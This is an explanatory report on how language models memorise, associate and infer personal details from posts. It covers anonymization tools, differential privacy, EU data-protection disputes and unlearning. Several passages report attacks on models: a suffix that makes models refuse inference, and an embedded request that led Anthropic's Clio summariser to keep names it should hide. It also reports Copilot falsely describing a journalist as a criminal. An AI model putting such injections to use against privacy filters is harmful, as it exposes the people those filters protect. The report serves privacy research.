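People have always been able to identify strangers from small clues without a language model. Lermen and colleagues accept that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues their system relied on, but they argue that the cost has changed. Their agent cost between $1 and $4 per person, so trying 10,000 accounts would cost at most $40,000. Staab and colleagues estimate that models were 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the researchers' own labelling, so 112 hours of work would take 28 minutes.

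*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with human experts. Each received the names and workplaces of 30 academics who had agreed to take part, and could search the web. The experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. The agent, using GPT-4o, took about five minutes per person and found 70, of which 92% were correct and about five were false or unsupported. It refused to profile 30% of the academics. The test shows how quickly an agent can profile a named person, but it doesn't measure how well a model can identify someone from anonymous posts.

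The objection is therefore strongest for people whom someone already has a reason to look for. The nurse's colleague could recognise her without any software, and a careful human would make fewer mistakes than a model. But few people would pay an investigator to spend hours on an ordinary member of a support forum. A model costs a few dollars per person, so an employer, a fraudster or a government could use one to investigate every member, and would have little reason to verify each answer.

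## What can be done before a model learns a post?

The nurse has the most control over her post before she publishes it, because nobody can copy, search for or train on what she doesn't post to the forum. After that, she depends on the developers, who can delete parts of the text, remove extra copies or change how they train the model.

### Marking disclosures and making them vaguer

Dou and colleagues built two tools for people drafting posts. A detector highlights passages that reveal something personal, and a second model suggests less specific wording for the passages the writer wants to change. The researchers call this rewording abstraction.

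They made the detector by fine-tuning existing language models on 5,761 sentences from their Reddit corpus, then tested it on 400 others. The score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A highlight counted as correct if it contained the annotators' passage or lay inside it, and the shorter of the two was more than half as long as the longer. The best detector averaged 65.7 out of 100, compared with 57.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. If its precision and recall were equal, the detector missed about a third of disclosures, and about a third of its highlights were wrong. It scored 73 for location, but only 59 for health and 49 for family, the categories that matter most in the nurse's post.

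The abstraction model offers three alternatives for each passage. For example, it might change "I just turned 32" to "I recently entered my early 30s". Human raters gave its suggestions 3.2 out of 5 for privacy and 4 out of 5 for keeping the message useful. The privacy score measures how much detail the model removed, not whether a stranger could still identify the writer.

The nurse's post could become vaguer in two steps:

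| Version | Text | What readers can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27F, night-shift nurse in Leeds, back living with my mum, can't stop crying since the diagnosis. | |
| Less specific | Woman in my late 20s, work nights in healthcare in the north of England, back living with family, can't stop crying since the diagnosis. | Suggest a support group in Leeds, or explain how sick leave works for nurses |
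| Least specific | Young adult, work shifts, living with family again, feeling low since some bad health news. | Explain British sick pay, give advice on sleeping after night shifts, or notice how badly she is coping |

With the middle version, she gains a lot of privacy and loses little support. Suppose the north of England has 15 million people, half of them female, with one in 20 in their late twenties, one in 12 working in healthcare, and a quarter of those healthcare workers on nights (the shares are illustrative). About 7,800 people would match, compared with the 33 who matched her age, sex, job, shift and city in the earlier example. The last version protects her better, but strangers could offer little more than sympathy.

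Abstraction protects the detail it removes against every route. If the nurse never writes "Leeds", a model can't reproduce it from her post or associate it with her username. But someone may still be able to infer it from the remaining words. Reddit users who tried the detector also left most of the risky passages unchanged.

### Testing a rewrite against a model's guesses

Newer tools check for leftover clues by using a language model as a test attacker. The attacker infers the writer's age, job, location and other attributes, and cites the words it relied on. The tool changes those words, scores how well the new text keeps the meaning, and repeats until the attacker can infer nothing more or a set number of rounds has passed. Staab and colleagues introduced this approach, and several teams refined it in 2026.

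Yan and colleagues added a way to find the individual words that contribute most to an inference. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters that can run on the writer's own computer, so writers don't have to send private drafts to an AI company to make them safer. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first has a model identify what a post is for, then keeps the details that this purpose requires. In the nurse's case, such a tool might keep the crying and the diagnosis but make the city less specific.

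| Method | Correct inferences before | After | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 71.2% | 28.4% | 86.7% |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, balanced setting | 62.0% | 26.0% | 81.5% |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, most private setting | 62.0% | 19.5% | 68.3% |
| Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, harder texts, balanced setting | 78.1% | 37.9% | 78.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | 65.0% | 35.3% | 92.3% |

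The methods can't be ranked from these rows, because the teams used different test texts and attackers and measured utility differently. A utility score can also hide a loss of meaning that would matter to someone asking for help. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh average three scores, for readability, meaning and the absence of invented content. In their balanced setting, readability was 99% but meaning only 61%, and in the most private setting meaning fell to 42%. Shen and colleagues' rewrites scored 96% for meaning, but an attacker could infer more from them.

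Some attributes are much easier to hide than others. When the attacker was a smaller model, Yan and colleagues' rewriting cut its accuracy from 74% to 7% for location, but only from 79% to 53% for gender, which an attacker can often guess correctly without any clues. In Shen and colleagues' main test, the attacker inferred income about as often after rewriting (75%) as before (74%).

Yan and colleagues also tried ending a text with a string of odd characters and words chosen to make a model refuse to infer anything. Combined with rewriting, this cut several open models' accuracy to below 5%. The researchers needed a model's internal probabilities to find such a string, and companies such as OpenAI don't fully provide them. Anyone who noticed the string could also delete it before asking a model about the text.

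An attacker with web access is harder to stop. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) started with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published and kept 53 in which an AI agent had identified the person interviewed. They then edited the transcripts in different ways and had three agents try to identify the people again.

| Editing method | People identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
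|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| A short request to a chatbot to anonymize the text | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0–7 | 72–76% |

"Useful content" here means facts about the speakers' backgrounds matched with what they said. Li and colleagues' method first uses a model with web search to list each transcript's distinctive details, beyond standard attributes such as age and job. It then replaces only those details and the standard attributes. When the researchers limited the method to eight standard attributes, agents identified between 3 and 14 people, which suggests that the unusual details matter. For the nurse, such a detail could be the date of a ward party or an odd phrase from a consultant. But even if today's agents can't identify someone from a text, a better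 agent might do so next year, and by then others may have copied the post.

### Long histories, throwaway accounts and false details

These tools mostly treat one text at a time, but a regular forum member writes hundreds of posts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) tested rewriting on Reddit posts and blogs. When a tool rewrote posts separately, the risk that someone could link them to their author grew with the number of posts. Choosing the rewrites for a whole account together reduced this risk with little loss of meaning.

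Writing style can link a post to its author. In *I Am No One* (2026), software that attributed texts to their authors had an F1 score of 66 on the original texts, 53 after ordinary paraphrasing, and 26 after rewriting aimed at each author's style.

The nurse could instead post from a throwaway account that she uses once. This mainly blocks association, because a model or a search can't connect the diagnosis with her usual username unless something else links them. A model could still reproduce the post verbatim or make inferences from it. A throwaway also works less well if she returns with updates, because the account then acquires a history. Lermen and colleagues succeeded in matching separate halves of Reddit users' histories, which suggests that a new username is weak protection for someone who keeps writing about the same things in the same way.

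The nurse could also give false details, as some Reddit users do. If she wrote that she was 31 and lived in Sheffield, a model that memorized the post would store the wrong age and city. But false details work only if the rest of the post supports them. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh rewarded their model for making the attacker guess wrongly, it learned to disguise clues instead of removing them, and a stronger attacker recovered some of the originals. On the harder texts, inference accuracy was 43% with this reward and 38% with one that discouraged any confident guess.

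False details can also make the advice worse. Changing the city in a post about grief does little harm, but changing a diagnosis could lead to dangerous suggestions. And if the invented nurse in Sheffield resembles a real one, readers may blame or pity the wrong person.

### What developers' filters miss

Most people will never run their drafts through an anonymizer, so protection depends largely on what developers remove from the training data. Filters that look for fixed formats can keep a model from reproducing an email address or phone number verbatim, but not a sentence like the nurse's.

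Developers can also ask a language model to find personal details, including names. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into short texts that could describe either a person or a thing. In one, someone finds "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Adomite is a real surname that differs by one letter from the mineral adamite.

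The models found between 59% and 87% of these names. For common American first names, all but one model found at least 96%. Names that resemble minerals were the hardest, and no model found more than 61% of them. Two conventional detection tools did no better overall, finding 72% and 83% of the names. The researchers wrote the texts to be confusing, and untrained people also missed about a third of the unusual names they saw, so a filter would probably do better on ordinary posts. Even so, a filter like this protects people with common names better than people with unusual ones.

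Usernames may matter more on forums. Pham and colleagues tested three models on over 4,000 Reddit usernames made of ordinary words joined by hyphens, and the models found only 19% to 37%. If a developer removes the username above the nurse's post but misses it in a reply thanking her, a model can still associate her account with a hospital job.

Text can also interfere with the filter that reads it. The researchers tested Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with Claude without revealing who took part. When a message included a request to keep an unusual name "intact", Clio's summaries included the name 18% of the time, up from 4%.

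A perfect name filter would block much association, but a model could still reproduce the rest of the text verbatim. Removing duplicates helps more against verbatim reproduction, because repetition makes memorization much more likely. It helps less against association, since a nurse may mention her job in fifty different sentences, and neither method does anything against inference.

### One person's details can expose another's

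Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) that what a model reveals about one person depends partly on whose details are in the rest of the training data. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia passages, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on the passages. They then prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

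Researchers trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%, to see what happens when more people contribute data. The model trained on half of them produced 57 addresses, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. Some of the increase came from people whose addresses were in every model's training data. The model trained on all the addresses produced about 7.5 times as many from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone.

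Removing people from the training data also had side effects. The researchers deleted every address the model had produced and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model no longer produced those addresses, but it produced new ones. The researchers had to repeat this four times before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs don't fully explain this, because models retrained without deletions revealed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses already had fairly high probabilities in the first model, so they had probably been close to appearing.

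The model began to output some addresses only later in training, when it reached similar text, such as another address with the same first name. These made up as much as a third of the memorized addresses. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 of them, removed the later text containing matching names and repeated that part of the training. The model then output only 10 of the 177.

The nurse's privacy could therefore change when other forum members opt out or new ones join, even if her post stays the same. Removing someone's details still protects that person, but developers who test a model for leaks should repeat the test after every change to the data. The experiment used email addresses, which share many first names and domains, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary sentences.

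### Differential privacy

Filters depend on recognising what is private. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any single record can change the trained model, whatever the record contains. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in only one record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

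Pr stands for probability, and the inequality must hold in both directions. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models trained without the nurse's post would complete its opening with "Leeds". If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so at most about 7.4 in 1,000 models trained with her post would do so. A stranger who sees "Leeds" therefore learns little about whether the post was in the training data.

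Developers achieve this by changing the training step. For each record, the software calculates a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's parameters that would make that record more probable. It then limits the gradient's overall size, which is called clipping:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, C ÷ ‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient, ‖g‖ is its size and C is the limit. If an unusual post has a gradient five times the limit, the software clips it to a fifth of its size. The software then adds up the clipped gradients of many records, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the average to update the model. The effect of one post is hard to distinguish from the noise, but the model can still learn patterns that many records share.

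*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model of 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, using an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Each update combined about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The team gave the model the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data and found no memorization, even when they counted continuations that differed slightly from the original. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

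Training with differential privacy produced a much weaker model. *VaultGemma* reports that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The model answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

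Weaker models can also make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics new to the model, software judged 37.7% of its claims correct when it was trained without differential privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with a stricter ε of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at the stricter setting it had learned almost nothing measurable from the articles.

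The noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact must recur several times before such a model learns it. The nurse would want that for her diagnosis, but the same limit applies to rare facts that people want a model to know. When the model hasn't learned a fact, it tends to produce something false, which could include a false claim about her.

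A writer can also apply differential privacy to the text itself by randomly replacing words before publishing. In Li and colleagues' test, the strictest version prevented all identifications but left none of the useful content. The loosest version kept 59% of that content, but agents still identified between 4 and 10 of the 53 people.

### Protecting a record is not the same as protecting a person

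VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, even if two sequences contain the same text. A person with a long posting history appears in many sequences, and the limit weakens with each one. If k sequences concern the same person, the general rule replaces ε with k × ε:

| Sequences about one person | Combined ε | Largest possible increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
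| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times |

The allowance δ grows as well. At ten sequences the guarantee gives almost no protection, and a regular forum member may have hundreds. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect may be far smaller, especially if each post reveals something different. But if the nurse mentions her night shifts in 300 posts, the model may learn the association as it would any other common pattern.

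A developer could treat everything one person wrote as a single record and clip its combined effect on the model. This would need more noise, or many more people to keep the same accuracy. The developer would also have to know which accounts belong to the same person, so a throwaway account that protects the nurse from strangers would weaken this protection. Posts in which friends and relatives mention her would still count as part of their records.

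Differential privacy is the developer's strongest measure against verbatim reproduction of a post that appears once, and it also limits association based on a single record. But it has to cover all stages of training. If a company applies it only while fine-tuning an assistant on a forum's posts, it doesn't protect anything the original model had already memorized. Differential privacy also doesn't block inference, which relies on patterns that many people's posts share.

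## Can a personal detail be removed from a trained model?

A developer can delete the nurse's post from its training data, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Whether she can demand a change to the model depends partly on whether the law treats the model as containing her personal data. European regulators have disagreed about this.

### Do the parameters contain personal data?

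*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg, argues that a language model stores no personal data. Its first argument is about tokens, the pieces into which text is split for the model. Software might split the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns how these tend to follow one another. In the authority's view, that "ller" often follows "Mü" is a fact about German, not about anyone called Mia Müller. By this reasoning, a word fragment is not personal data because it doesn't identify one person, as a library card number does.

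The authority's second argument relies on EU case law, which counts a person as identifiable only if someone could identify them lawfully and without disproportionate effort. It says that extracting training data takes expertise and money, may be illegal in Germany, and proves nothing unless the attacker can compare the output with the original training data. It concludes that people can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. It also concludes that a company could lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

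Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, reject most of this. They point out that GPT-4 has a single token for "Müller", and that a model's internal representation of a token depends on the words around it, so "Müller" after "Thomas" differs from "Müller" after "Gerd" (both are famous footballers). Turning text into numbers doesn't make it anonymous either, because computers store every document as numbers. A pattern in language can also be a fact about a person, as with "Obama" often following "2008 US presidential election winner". But they accept that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, and about prompts too vague to pick out one person.

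The Hubble experiment supports them on the first argument. Wei and colleagues' models could complete a fictional person's long identification number when given the rest of the biography, and general patterns of English would not predict that number. Hamburg's argument about effort is harder to dismiss, since most successful extractions have relied on many copies of a text or on a prompt that already contained most of it. But extraction can become easier as methods improve.

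Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. According to the opinion, personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, including the cost, time and technology available.

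The test is strict because both risks must be insignificant "for any data subject". Suppose a model trained on details of 100 million people would reveal something about one in a million of them. The average risk is tiny, but the model would still expose 100 people, and it would not be anonymous if anyone could obtain their details by reasonable means. Low average success rates in extraction studies therefore can't show that a model is anonymous. One successful extraction also doesn't show that a model contains anything about the nurse.

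### What regulators and courts have done since

Not all other German regulators shared Hamburg's view. In October 2024, the authority in Baden-Württemberg noted that people may be identifiable even when a system encodes data as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

Hamburg's regulator may have abandoned the argument. Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that he did so in May 2025, at the Cologne court's hearing on Meta's AI training. Her account comes from two people who were there, one of them on the side suing Meta. The official minutes record that he made a statement but not what he said. A second attempt to stop Meta's training failed that August, when a court in Schleswig-Holstein ruled that the matter wasn't urgent enough for an emergency application.

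In copyright cases, courts have examined more directly what a model stores. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, against OpenAI. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the court considered song lyrics to be physically fixed in OpenAI's models because the models could reproduce them. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, the court compared this to an mp3 file, which also isn't an exact copy of a recording. GEMA won a similar case against Suno, a music generator, in July 2026. At the time, the Suno judgment wasn't final and the OpenAI case was under appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026).

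A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, finding that the model's parameters had never contained a copy of the works. The two courts may have disagreed partly because their evidence differed. Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes the British judgment as finding no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works, whereas the model in the Munich case had reproduced the lyrics almost in full.

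These rulings suggest that a court could treat a post as stored in a model if the model can recite it. They offer less guidance on a model that links the nurse's name to her job in words she never wrote. That model may not have copied her post, but the link could still be personal data.

### Why a search engine is easier to correct

The GDPR gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them, correct it if it is wrong, and in some cases have it erased. PPC Land (2026) reports that 72% of participants in Staufer and Morehouse's audit wanted AI models to erase or correct personal data about them.

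Removing a page from search results is fairly simple. A search engine has an index of which pages contain which words. Someone who wants a page removed from the results for their name sends the company the page's address, and if the company agrees, it changes the index. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites figures showing that Google receives removal requests for an average of 47,000 addresses a month. Google approves between 48% and 97% of requests in sensitive categories such as crime, home addresses and sexual orientation, but only 3% to 34% in others, including content that people wrote themselves. The nurse might therefore have trouble removing her own post even from search results.

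Courts have applied the law on search engines to AI training. Freshfields (2025) notes that the Cologne court relied on that law when considering sensitive information that people post about others, as the nurse may have done with her mother's diagnosis. But unlike a search engine, a model has no index that connects a name to a page, so its developer can't look the nurse up and list what the model has learned about her.

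The developer can't find out whether the model will still reveal the detail by trying every question either. With a simple database, an engineer can check which queries return a person's details. But a chatbot accepts any text as a prompt, small changes in wording can change the answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers. The developer could ask 1,000 questions without learning anything about the nurse and still miss one that would reveal something.

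### Finding the links a model has learned

Staufer simplifies the problem by treating a personal fact as a link between a person, a property and a value. If the nurse were called Ann Shaw, one such link would be (Ann Shaw, occupation, nurse). A tester can then measure whether the model connects her to "nurse" more strongly than to other jobs.

The method puts the true value and 100 alternatives into the same sentence, such as "Ann Shaw's occupation is nurse". It measures the model's error on each sentence, as in training (lower means more likely). It then repeats the test with names that look similar to the real one:

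score = average error with similar names − error with the real name

Staufer's full formula also compares the name with a generic phrase such as "this person", but that comparison cancels out at the setting used in the study. The figures below are made up.

| Occupation | Error with "Ann Shaw" | Average error with similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.1 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Teacher | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
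| Carpenter | 7.5 | 7.4 | −0.1 |

The model gives "teacher" the highest probability as Ann Shaw's job, but the probability is about the same for anyone with a similar name. "Nurse" becomes much more likely when her exact name is used, so it gets the highest score. Staufer counts a link as memorized when the true value has the highest score. This method can reveal a link that wouldn't appear in an ordinary answer.

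Staufer tested whether 15 models had memorized the occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship of 200 people from Wikidata, a public database. Half of the people were well known and half less so. A strict count required the true value to rank first in all 11 wordings of a sentence. By that count, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had memorized 38.8% of these details for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people exceeded 80% for every type of detail.

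The lenient count may be closer to the legal test, because a detail is still obtainable if one reasonable question reveals it and others fail. But this count is also more likely to include lucky guesses. If a model ranked 101 values at random in 11 independent tests, the true value would come first at least once about 10% of the time. That is far too low to explain a rate above 80%, but a lucky guess could matter in a dispute about one person.

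The nurse is probably less exposed than even the less well-known people in the study, who all had Wikidata entries. The test also requires the true values, so she would have to give a company her diagnosis before it could check whether its model had learned it. The test can only find links that someone thinks to look for.

### Retraining without the data

The most thorough way to remove the nurse's post is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The new model can't have memorized the post if no copy remains. But the developer would have to find every quotation and paraphrase, and every friend's post that mentions the same facts. Removing one person's details can also cause the retrained model to reveal someone else's, as happened in the earlier experiment with email addresses.

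Retraining is also expensive. Wei and colleagues used 200,000 hours of processor time for the Hubble project, whose largest models have only 8 billion parameters. A company is unlikely to retrain a much larger commercial model every time someone asks it to erase a post.

A developer can reduce the amount of retraining by planning ahead. One method divides the training data into segments and saves the model's parameters during training, so that the developer can return to a saved version and retrain only the part affected by a request. This works best when a person's data is in one segment. If the nurse's posts are spread across 20 segments, removing them could require retraining on all 20.

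### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is meant to remove a detail by adjusting the finished model. A developer usually starts with one set of texts to forget and another to retain. A simple method reverses ordinary training on the first set, making those texts less probable, and continues ordinary training on the second to limit the damage. Removing only the intended detail is difficult because the same parameters contribute to many different answers. Hacker (2026), in *AI in EU Law*, describes precise removal from a model's parameters as "technically near-infeasible".

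Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. Two of the methods disrupt the model's internal patterns when it processes the unwanted text. The third, SatImp, lowers the probability of the unwanted words, some more than others. The researchers tried to make the model forget half of the fictional biographies that had appeared 256 times in its training data. They used general Wikipedia text as the text the model should retain.

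To check the results, the researchers gave the model the beginning of each biography and had it choose the correct continuation from a list. They compared its accuracy with that of another Hubble model that had never trained on any of the biographies.

| Biographies | Copies in training | Successful unlearning would mean | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forget | 256 | Accuracy falls to that of the model that never saw them | Accuracy moved towards that level |
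| To keep | 256 | No change | Accuracy fell |
| Never in the training data | 0 | No change | Accuracy fell |

None of the methods removed the chosen biographies while leaving the rest intact. SatImp came closest. The results were similar when the researchers used the biographies they wanted to keep as the set to retain, although the other two methods did worse. Removing the nurse's details could therefore make the model less accurate about other people in similar texts, including people who want it to describe them correctly.

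The experiment was a hard test of unlearning because the biographies all followed the same template and the model had memorized them strongly. A post with only a few copies might be easier to remove. But unlike real developers, Wei and colleagues knew exactly which texts to remove and had a model trained without them for comparison. A company that already had such a model could use it instead of unlearning.

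Low accuracy on one test also doesn't prove that a detail is gone. Staufer cites studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information with carefully designed prompts or a little further training. A developer checking a removal should therefore confirm that the original question no longer produces the detail, and also test several other wordings and try to recover it.

Requests from many people would make the problem worse. Binns and Edwards note that removing more text does more damage to a model, although processing requests in batches does less harm than handling them one at a time. They also expect people who appear in only a few texts to be easier to remove, which may help the nurse more than a celebrity.

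### Editing one fact

If a model says something false about someone, the person may want it to give the correct information rather than say nothing. Researchers can find the parts of a model that contribute most to a particular fact and change those parts. For example, they can edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and the change can hold even when a question describes the tower without naming it. Binns and Edwards cite later work that inserted tens of thousands of facts into a model, but warn that each edit can affect the rest of the model.

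In Staufer's terms, an edit keeps the person and the property but replaces the value. This suits a wrong date of birth, like the one in noyb's 2024 complaint about ChatGPT. It is less suitable for a true detail that someone wants to keep private. If a developer replaced the nurse's diagnosis with another illness, the model would contain a false claim about her. Even if an edit removed her occupation, the model might still associate her with night shifts and a hospital ward, and someone could work out her job from those.

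### Martin Bernklau and the blocked name

Companies often take the cheaper option of stopping the chatbot from displaying the answer. Magnussen and Böhme's *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* describes what happened to Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who reports on court cases. In August 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described him as a child abuser who had confessed in court, a con man who had defrauded widows, and an escaped psychiatric patient. It also gave his phone number and home address. The crimes were real, but Bernklau had only reported on them.

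Microsoft responded with an output filter that prevented Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all. Such a filter checks an answer before the user sees it and blocks it if it contains a forbidden name, but doesn't change the model's parameters. If the model had associated Bernklau with the crimes, it would still do so, and another product that used the same model without the filter could repeat the claim.

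Copilot presented Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The published details don't show whether the mistake came from the model's training or from articles that Copilot found on the web. In either case, there may have been no false source to delete, because Bernklau's articles could be entirely accurate. Deleting them might have removed the connection between him and the crimes, but it would also have removed his work.

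The filter caused a similar problem. Magnussen and Böhme point out that if Copilot can't mention a journalist, readers and potential employers may not find his work. A name filter can also block answers about other people with the same name, and it can miss a description that doesn't use the name, such as "the court reporter from Tübingen".

Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, had objected to this solution a year earlier. ChatGPT had told people that he was dead, and when he asked OpenAI to erase his data, the company appeared to block his name. Hanff replied that this wasn't erasure and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 entirely. Binns and Edwards found no sign that it had done so. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models in several consumer protection cases, but a regulator is unlikely to require this over an error about one person.

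The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would not require perfect removal. As Hacker describes it, developers would have to make "proportionate efforts" to remove sensitive data they find, or protect it, and take effective steps against memorization. He wants the law to require the best available methods, but accepts that even these may not prevent memorization completely.

Blocking is still useful because it can stop a harmful answer within hours, while the developer looks for a better solution. But the developer should tell the person that it has only blocked the answer, because someone who is told their data has been erased may stop checking whether the claim appears elsewhere.

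### The inference remains

Suppose a developer removes every trace of the nurse's posts, and tests confirm that the model no longer connects her name with her job. If someone then pasted in a new comment of hers about handovers, twelve-hour shifts and the bus to Leeds, the model could still use what it learned from other people's posts to infer that she is a nurse. A filter on her name wouldn't help if the comment didn't contain it.

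The EDPB recognises that developers often design models to make inferences about people who were not in the training data. To stop a model from inferring that someone is a nurse, a developer would have to weaken the connection between nursing and everything nurses write about. The model would then be less useful to nurses seeking advice about their shifts, and it might still make the inference from clues the developer had missed.

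Editing and unlearning can remove a stored link between the nurse and her occupation, but the model can still infer her occupation from the text it is given. The developer could train the model to refuse to guess people's jobs or illnesses, although this would limit its answers without removing the knowledge that makes such guesses possible. The nurse may have a clearer legal claim over the answer itself, since even the Hamburg authority accepted that people's rights cover a chatbot's output.
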